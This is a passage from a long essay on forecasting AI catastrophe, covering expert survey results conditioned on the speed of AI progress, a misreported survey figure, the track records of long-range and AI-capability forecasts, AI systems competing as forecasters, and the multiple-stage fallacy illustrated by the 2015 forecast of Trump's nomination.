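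| Household robots | Slowly load a dishwasher in some homes | Do it as fast as most people in any US home | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |

Since AI might be far ahead in software and behind in robotics, panelists judge which scenario fits best overall.

For catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT's definition, which requires more than 10% of people to die. The experts' median probabilities that AI will cause one were:

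| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecast risk is about 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress up to 2030, and five times as high up to the later dates. The ratio may shrink because the scenarios end in 2030. Progress that is slow until then could still speed up over the next 70 years, so the 2% already includes some danger from very capable AI.

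In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability for this event by 2100 was 12% with no assumption about the speed of AI progress, higher than the LEAP experts' figure for rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2.13% was close to LEAP's figure for slow progress. Much of the difference between the two sets of experts probably arises because LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers who don't specialize in AI risk.

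The whole difference between 2% and 10% should not be attributed to speed, because a world with slow progress could differ from one with rapid progress in other ways. Progress might be slow because a war has cut off the supply of chips or because governments have regulated AI strictly, and either would itself affect the risk of catastrophe. The institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the additional risk from rapid progress.

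In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules. Most of the panel expects a smaller disaster. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, and the experts put it at 62%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035.

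The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The experts' median was 15% under rapid AI progress. The institute then divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Panelists disagreed about AI's share partly because they differed on what to count. Those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave a low share treated the other dangers as largely separate. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a missile launch and a government responds with nuclear weapons. Some panelists would count this as an AI catastrophe and others as a nuclear one.

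The next survey, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. These forecasts are compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a median does not depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are.

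### The misreported 23%

Getting a single probability of catastrophe from these figures requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, released in November 2025, appeared to provide that probability, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario.

But the institute had actually asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A commenter on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

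The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. In a slightly simplified version of the example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is then:

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 35%

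This is her best answer under squared error, which LEAP uses to score such questions. If the institute scored absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%.

By the same calculation, if this expert had answered 23%, she would have given rapid progress only about a 5% chance. But if she expected nobody to choose "rapid" unless it happened, the same answer would mean she gave it a 27% chance. So the published figure is compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

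Some panelists may also have misunderstood the question. It was more than three pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel said he had made this mistake.

The institute corrected the paper and the launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Karger defended asking experts to predict the vote, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and the vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. Even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of how the others will vote.

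titotal accepted that forecasts need scoring but thought one question could not do both jobs. Someone who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will vote at random. The suggested solution is to ask for the probability directly and add a separate question about the vote. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the results. It matters more here, because 23% is the number a reader would naturally combine with the catastrophe forecasts.

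### How fast the panel expects AI to improve

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked a different group of people for the probability of each of the three scenarios, with an expert panel to judge which one fits best. Economists gave rapid progress 14% on average, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%.

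LEAP's forecasts of AGI also suggest that rapid progress by 2030 is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

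Taking the "if" into account, someone who held exactly the experts' median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The rapid scenario sounds about as demanding as this definition of AGI, and it adds capable robots. If 20% is right for 2039, the chance of reaching everything in the rapid scenario by 2030 should be well below that. But the scenario only has to be the *best match* of the three, which is easier than coming true in full.

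The panel now expects AI to have a larger impact than it expected in 2025. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a roughly logarithmic scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their answer by less than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

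Some early results suggest the experts are still too cautious. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, three of which earlier models had already solved between them.

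Progress was also fast during the spring 2026 survey. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours. Both results are a reason to give rapid progress more than a 14% chance, though they concern only software, and the rapid scenario also requires robots that can fix a sink.

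### Combining the forecasts

One person's forecasts for the two scenarios combine by multiplying each by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. If progress can only be slow or rapid, the formula is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid)

With the experts' medians for 2100, and a 14% chance of rapid progress, this gives 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 10% ≈ 3.1%. Other probabilities of rapid progress give:

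| Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 14% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 23% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |

These results assume that moderate progress carries the same risk as slow progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios give a total risk between 3.1% and 6.9%. The total therefore depends more on the risk assigned to moderate progress than on whether rapid progress has a 14% or a 23% chance.

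There is a further problem, which is that the 2% and the 10% are medians and may come from different people. The formula works for any one person with consistent beliefs, but it need not work for a panel's medians. Take three invented panelists:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Ben | 20% | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
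| Cora | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 5.5% |

Combining the medians in the first three columns gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, but the median of the three people's overall risks is 5.5%. Combining averages can also give the wrong result. In this example it overstates the risk, because the person who most expects rapid progress also finds it the least dangerous. If the people who expected rapid progress were also the most afraid of it, the result would be too low.

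The remedy is to combine each person's forecasts before taking the median. Karger and colleagues also checked whether participants' forecasts for the scenarios were consistent with their overall forecasts, and let them revise answers that clashed. Without such a step, the 3.1% above only illustrates the method and can't be taken as the panel's view.

### Disagreement that remains

Someone who puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid must have an overall estimate between those figures, whatever they believe about speed. Forecasters' overall estimates differ by far more than a factor of five, so many forecasters must disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability, or about what happens to its abilities after 2030.

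Karger and colleagues tested a similar idea for the economy. Cunningham had argued that people mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy but disagree about whether anyone will build it. If so, their forecasts should converge when they all assume the same scenario.

The economists and AI experts disagreed more when they assumed rapid AI progress. With no assumption about AI, the median economist expected annual US growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert, from industry or policy, expected 3%. Under rapid progress, the forecasts were 3.5% and 5.3%. Forecasts within each group also varied more. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the forecasts and concluded that the experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how quickly it will arrive.

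This probably overstates how much they disagree about AI's effects, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only in 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI systems in 2050, and that difference would show up as a disagreement about the economy.

The evidence on catastrophe is thinner but similar. When the XPT's organizers asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. Splitting the forecast by the speed of progress is a natural first step, but narrowing the disagreement would also require splitting it by what happens after capable AI exists, such as whether people can control it and whether governments respond in time.

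The scenarios will also give limited feedback, because once the panel has voted in December 2030, the institute can score only the forecasts that assumed the winning scenario.

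## How past long-range and AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can score the LEAP panel's scenario forecasts until the end of 2030, but the outcomes of many older forecasts are already known. Some covered world politics up to 25 years ahead, and others covered AI one to three years ahead. They are the closest thing to a track record for forecasts of AI catastrophe, though hardly any of them were about events that bad.

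### Old forecasts that are hard to grade

The foundation Open Philanthropy makes forecasts about its own grants. To find out how far to trust the long-range ones, staff member Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more whose accuracy someone had checked. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that he found a few published evaluations and commissioned another, but learned very little from any of them.

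Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," with no standard for how reliable they had to be. Another from the same year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which may or may not include a chess computer. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but definitions of a city vary between sources, and the two sources the evaluators found had no figures for exactly that year.

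Knowing which forecasts came true would not be enough to measure skill, because hardly anyone had attached probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. No one had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted at the time, so Muehlhauser also couldn't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Most of the organizers seem to have had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

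In 2019 there was no good evidence on whether long-range forecasting works, and none of this shows that it fails. People often cite Tetlock's earlier research for the claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. But when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, accuracy had fallen less than he had assumed, and only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the scores.

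### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The rest of those forecasts have since reached their deadlines, and they avoid most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some participants specialized in the subject (15 in nuclear weapons and nine in borders), and the others were well-educated generalists.

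| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 25-year questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share that came true | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other participants' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The Brier scores are averages over all three time spans, and lower is better. The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, mainly because they were more accurate at picking out the right countries. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate for the period, a demanding comparison because nobody in 1988 could have known that rate. On borders, both groups beat the formula, but the specialists did no better than the others.

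So forecasting 25 years ahead isn't hopeless, at least for slow changes in world politics, but the evidence is thin. The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The 12% counts Pakistan and North Korea twice, because Tetlock asked about them in both years. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects where change is uncommon but not extremely rare, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

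It is also unclear whether AI risk is more like nuclear proliferation, in which case the AI experts' forecasts deserve extra weight, or border changes, in which case they don't. The study also can't help assess forecasts of very small probabilities, because participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points and rounded anything nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. The XPT experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have been rounded to zero on that scale.

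Participants also tended to raise their forecasts too little as the time span grew. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave lower figures for later dates than this formula implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or believed that the risk would fall with time. Someone who stays too close to their first number when forecasting AI will give too low a figure for 2100 even if their figure for 2030 is right.

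The study's question closest to existential risk was about nuclear war. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists have the better record. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the average logarithmic scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have scored −3.21 and the others −2.63, which reverses the ranking.

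### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The XPT's forecasts had a much shorter horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and four of the outcomes concern AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
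| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems had perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad, a year after the first gold-medal performance.

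By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

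The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, which assume either that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change is hard to beat on such questions, although it would have done badly on the AI tests. The same rule would be right about extinction every time until extinction happened.

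Since accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views on extinction, it doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

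### Forecasts made a year ahead

Other people have done better at predicting AI's test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The website AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most participants through its newsletter and the social network X. Many were early in their AI careers, and participants were more worried about AI than most people are. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

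| Test | At time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

These figures include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey. Some participants had not seen it when they answered.

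Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and the forecast for fixing software was too high. The forecast for Cybench missed by a wide margin. Epoch AI read participants' explanations and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was actually $30.4 billion. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it rose nearly fivefold. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

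Forecasters look much better in Epoch AI's review than in the XPT results, partly because forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three. The XPT's participants had also made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. But the choice of forecasters seems to matter too, because the LEAP panel did worse on FrontierMath, one of the same tests. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI Digest's participants had correctly expected 40% by the end of 2025.

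Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on short-run forecasts as those who expected it later. In the XPT, too, people with very different views of the long run had similar short-run records.

### Too slow or too fast

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists other forecasts that were too slow. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey at the end of 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars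 each. AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but Todd wasn't sure this would last, so he often picked a figure between the old trend and the new one. He thinks this is why his own early forecasts were too slow.

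His list covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, and anyone who extends a trend will predict progress that is too slow just after the trend has steepened. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went back to a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers dated 32 milestones, and judged that their forecasts for the first six years were about right overall. A well-known 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra did worse. It estimated when AI would match human abilities from the computing power that this might take, and its median date was around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast underestimated how quickly effective computing power would grow. Cotra later came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

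The most aggressive forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, imagined AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, which is reasonable because most people thought it absurdly fast.

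A more basic complaint is that these comparisons measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. The tasks that *AI 2027* forecast AI could complete with an 80% success rate were more than 100 times as long as the real ones. Real work is messier than a test with clear answers, so forecasters can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about what AI can do in an office. But this complaint doesn't apply to revenue, which most forecasters also underestimated.

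Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond, and forecasters have a poorer record of predicting those responses. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. These technical predictions mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly failed. If this pattern is general, people who were right about the speed of AI progress deserve some trust on when dangerous systems will exist, and much less on whether anyone will control them.

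### How many possible disasters a fair test would need

With a large enough set of results, we could tell whose extinction forecasts are better. Imagine a long list of independent possible disasters. One forecaster gives each a 3% chance, as the XPT's experts did for extinction caused by AI, and another gives each 0.38%, as the superforecasters did. Suppose the true rate is 3%.

Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster gains ln(0.03 / 0.0038) ≈ 2.07 on the second whenever a disaster happens, and loses ln(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 0.027 whenever one doesn't. The average gain per possible disaster is:

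0.03 × 2.07 − 0.97 × 0.027 ≈ 0.036

The unit is the *nat*, from "natural logarithm". A lead of ln 20, or about 3 nats, means that the results are 20 times as probable under the first forecaster's numbers as under the second's. Someone who began with no preference between the two would then give odds of 20 to 1 that the first is right. At 0.036 nats each, getting there takes about 3 / 0.036 ≈ 83 possible disasters on average. (Narayanan and Kapoor's example needed about a hundred million questions because their two forecasters gave different answers only when the true chance was below 1%.)

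Even 83 may not be enough, because the result depends on whether two or three disasters happen to occur:

| Disasters among the 83 | Chance of this, if the true rate is 3% | Odds that the 3% forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1 to 9 |
| One | 20% | About even |
| Two | 26% | 7 to 1 |
| Three or more | 46% | At least 58 to 1 |

There is an 8% chance that no disaster happens, and the evidence would then favor the wrong forecaster by 9 to 1. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is the true rate, getting the same 20 to 1 evidence in their favor takes about 160 possible disasters, because most of the evidence comes from disasters that don't happen.

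No such list exists. The XPT covered a handful of ways in which humanity might die out, and they aren't independent, since a war could set off a pandemic or lead people to give control to a badly tested AI system. Waiting doesn't help much either. Humanity's survival to 2030 will favor the superforecasters over the experts by a factor of 1.0002, and its survival to 2100 will favor them by a factor of 1.03.

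Evidence builds up much faster when the forecasters disagree about things that do happen. On the four AI tests in the XPT, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios favor the experts by about 65 to 1. The true figure is lower because rapid improvement in language models caused all four results, so anyone who didn't expect it was bound to be wrong four times. The four tests are fairly good evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better in 2022. They don't test the experts' view of what very capable AI would do to people, which accounts for most of the disagreement about extinction.

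### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasters build track records slowly, whereas a computer can answer thousands of questions in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data such as stock prices and interest rates, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

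In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

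Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, thought the caution deserved more prominence. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the AI systems had been compared with people who stopped forecasting two years earlier. Superforecasters normally work in teams and keep revising their forecasts, but in 2024 they had worked largely alone and made few updates. Many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little of the judgment that governments and companies pay for. The company also suspected AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price for each market question, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

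Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but an independent analysis lends some support to the suspicion about prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 ForecastBench entries were more accurate than the prices they had been shown. It found that 442 were clearly less accurate, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

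Dominus also compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without the market price. On ForecastBench's scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 71 by repeating the price. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a system copied it. But on market questions, "as good as a superforecaster" seems to mean "slightly better than the market, if at all". A system that relies on market prices will also be less useful where the market is thin or doesn't exist.

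Metaculus runs a separate contest in which AI systems compete with its best human forecasters, known as Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though four of the Pros finished ahead of every bot. A year earlier, the Pros had led by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, a bot held first place in August and bots took five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year before that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he also now works with a company that makes such systems.

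On short-term questions, the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. For forecasts of extinction, their records have the same weakness as the superforecasters', because the questions resolve within weeks or months. AI systems are also hard to test on old long-range questions, because the training data of a model trained on today's internet already includes the outcomes, such as Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

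### Conditional questions and mathematics

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse at forecasting conditional probabilities than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test. Poor forecasts of conditional probabilities directly affect decomposition, since every step after the first in a chain is a conditional probability.

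Causal questions are harder still, because two conditional forecasts can differ for reasons other than the condition, as with LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios. A recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already failing. Nobody can rerun the election to find out, so the institute plans to test AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization, where researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

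The other weak spot Alexander describes is AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, followed in September. Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859 and is also one of the seven prize problems (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed the next day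 that every step was valid.

One wrong forecast at 5% proves little, since one in twenty events given that probability should happen. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasters have any special problem with AI. But the superforecasters also gave the olympiad gold medal only a 2.3% chance, and most of the misses on Todd's list are underestimates of AI progress, so it seems reasonable to adjust forecasts of AI's abilities toward faster progress.

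It is harder to say how far to move forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI o-series model solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none did.

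## Multiplying stages: the 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's nomination

People also struggle with conditional probabilities, and a well-known forecast about American politics shows what this can do to a chain of them. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president at about 2%. He reached this figure by splitting Trump's path into what he called "six stages of doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each one:

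0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Trump won the nomination the next year. Silver pointed out in his May 2016 post-mortem that this alone doesn't show the forecast was bad. But he also admitted that his early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model, as Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reports. He now thought that 2% or 5% had been too low and 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, according to a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016).

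Trump's progress through the stages tests the forecast better than the final result does. If each of the six stages was a coin toss, his chance should have doubled every time he passed one, reaching 25% after the fourth. He had passed four by late March 2016, when prediction markets put his chance at about 75%. Silver himself had not kept to the coin-toss odds. Kiwiblog quotes his forecasts as 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and coin-toss odds would have given him at most a 6% chance.

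Correcting only the last two stages wouldn't have changed the August forecast by much. With the markets' combined figure for those two and 50% for each of the first four, the forecast is 0.5⁴ × 0.74 ≈ 4.6%. To reach 10%, Silver would also have had to give each of the first four stages about 61%. Few readers would have noticed the difference between 50% and 61% in any one stage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, used the forecast in a 2016 Facebook post as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone commits it by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a number that is much too small. He says this happens because forecasters ignore what success at the earlier stages would imply about the later ones, are reluctant to give any stage a high probability,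 and leave out other ways of reaching the outcome.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The chain rule requires the probability of each step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump, as he seemed in August 2015, trying to win delegates in the spring. A Trump who had already survived the scrutiny and won early states would have been a much stronger candidate.

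Suppose that an outcome requires five steps, and that the world is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable to it. In a favorable world each step has a 90% chance, whatever happened at the other steps, and in an unfavorable world each has a 30% chance. The overall chance of any one step is then 60%. Multiplying the five overall chances gives:

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

But the true probability that all five happen is the average over the two worlds:

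0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 29.6%

Almost all of this comes from the favorable world. Multiplying was fine, but 60% was the right number only for the first step. Each success makes it more likely that the world is favorable, which raises the chance of the next success:

| Step | Chance that the world is favorable, given the earlier successes | Chance of this step, given the earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
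| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

The figures in the last column multiply to 29.6%. The error also grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps of the same kind, multiplying the overall chances gives 0.6%, while the true figure is about 17%.

Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, in which case multiplying their overall chances gives too high a figure. A candidate who can campaign hard in only one of two states may have a 50% chance of winning each but almost no chance of winning both, while multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25%.

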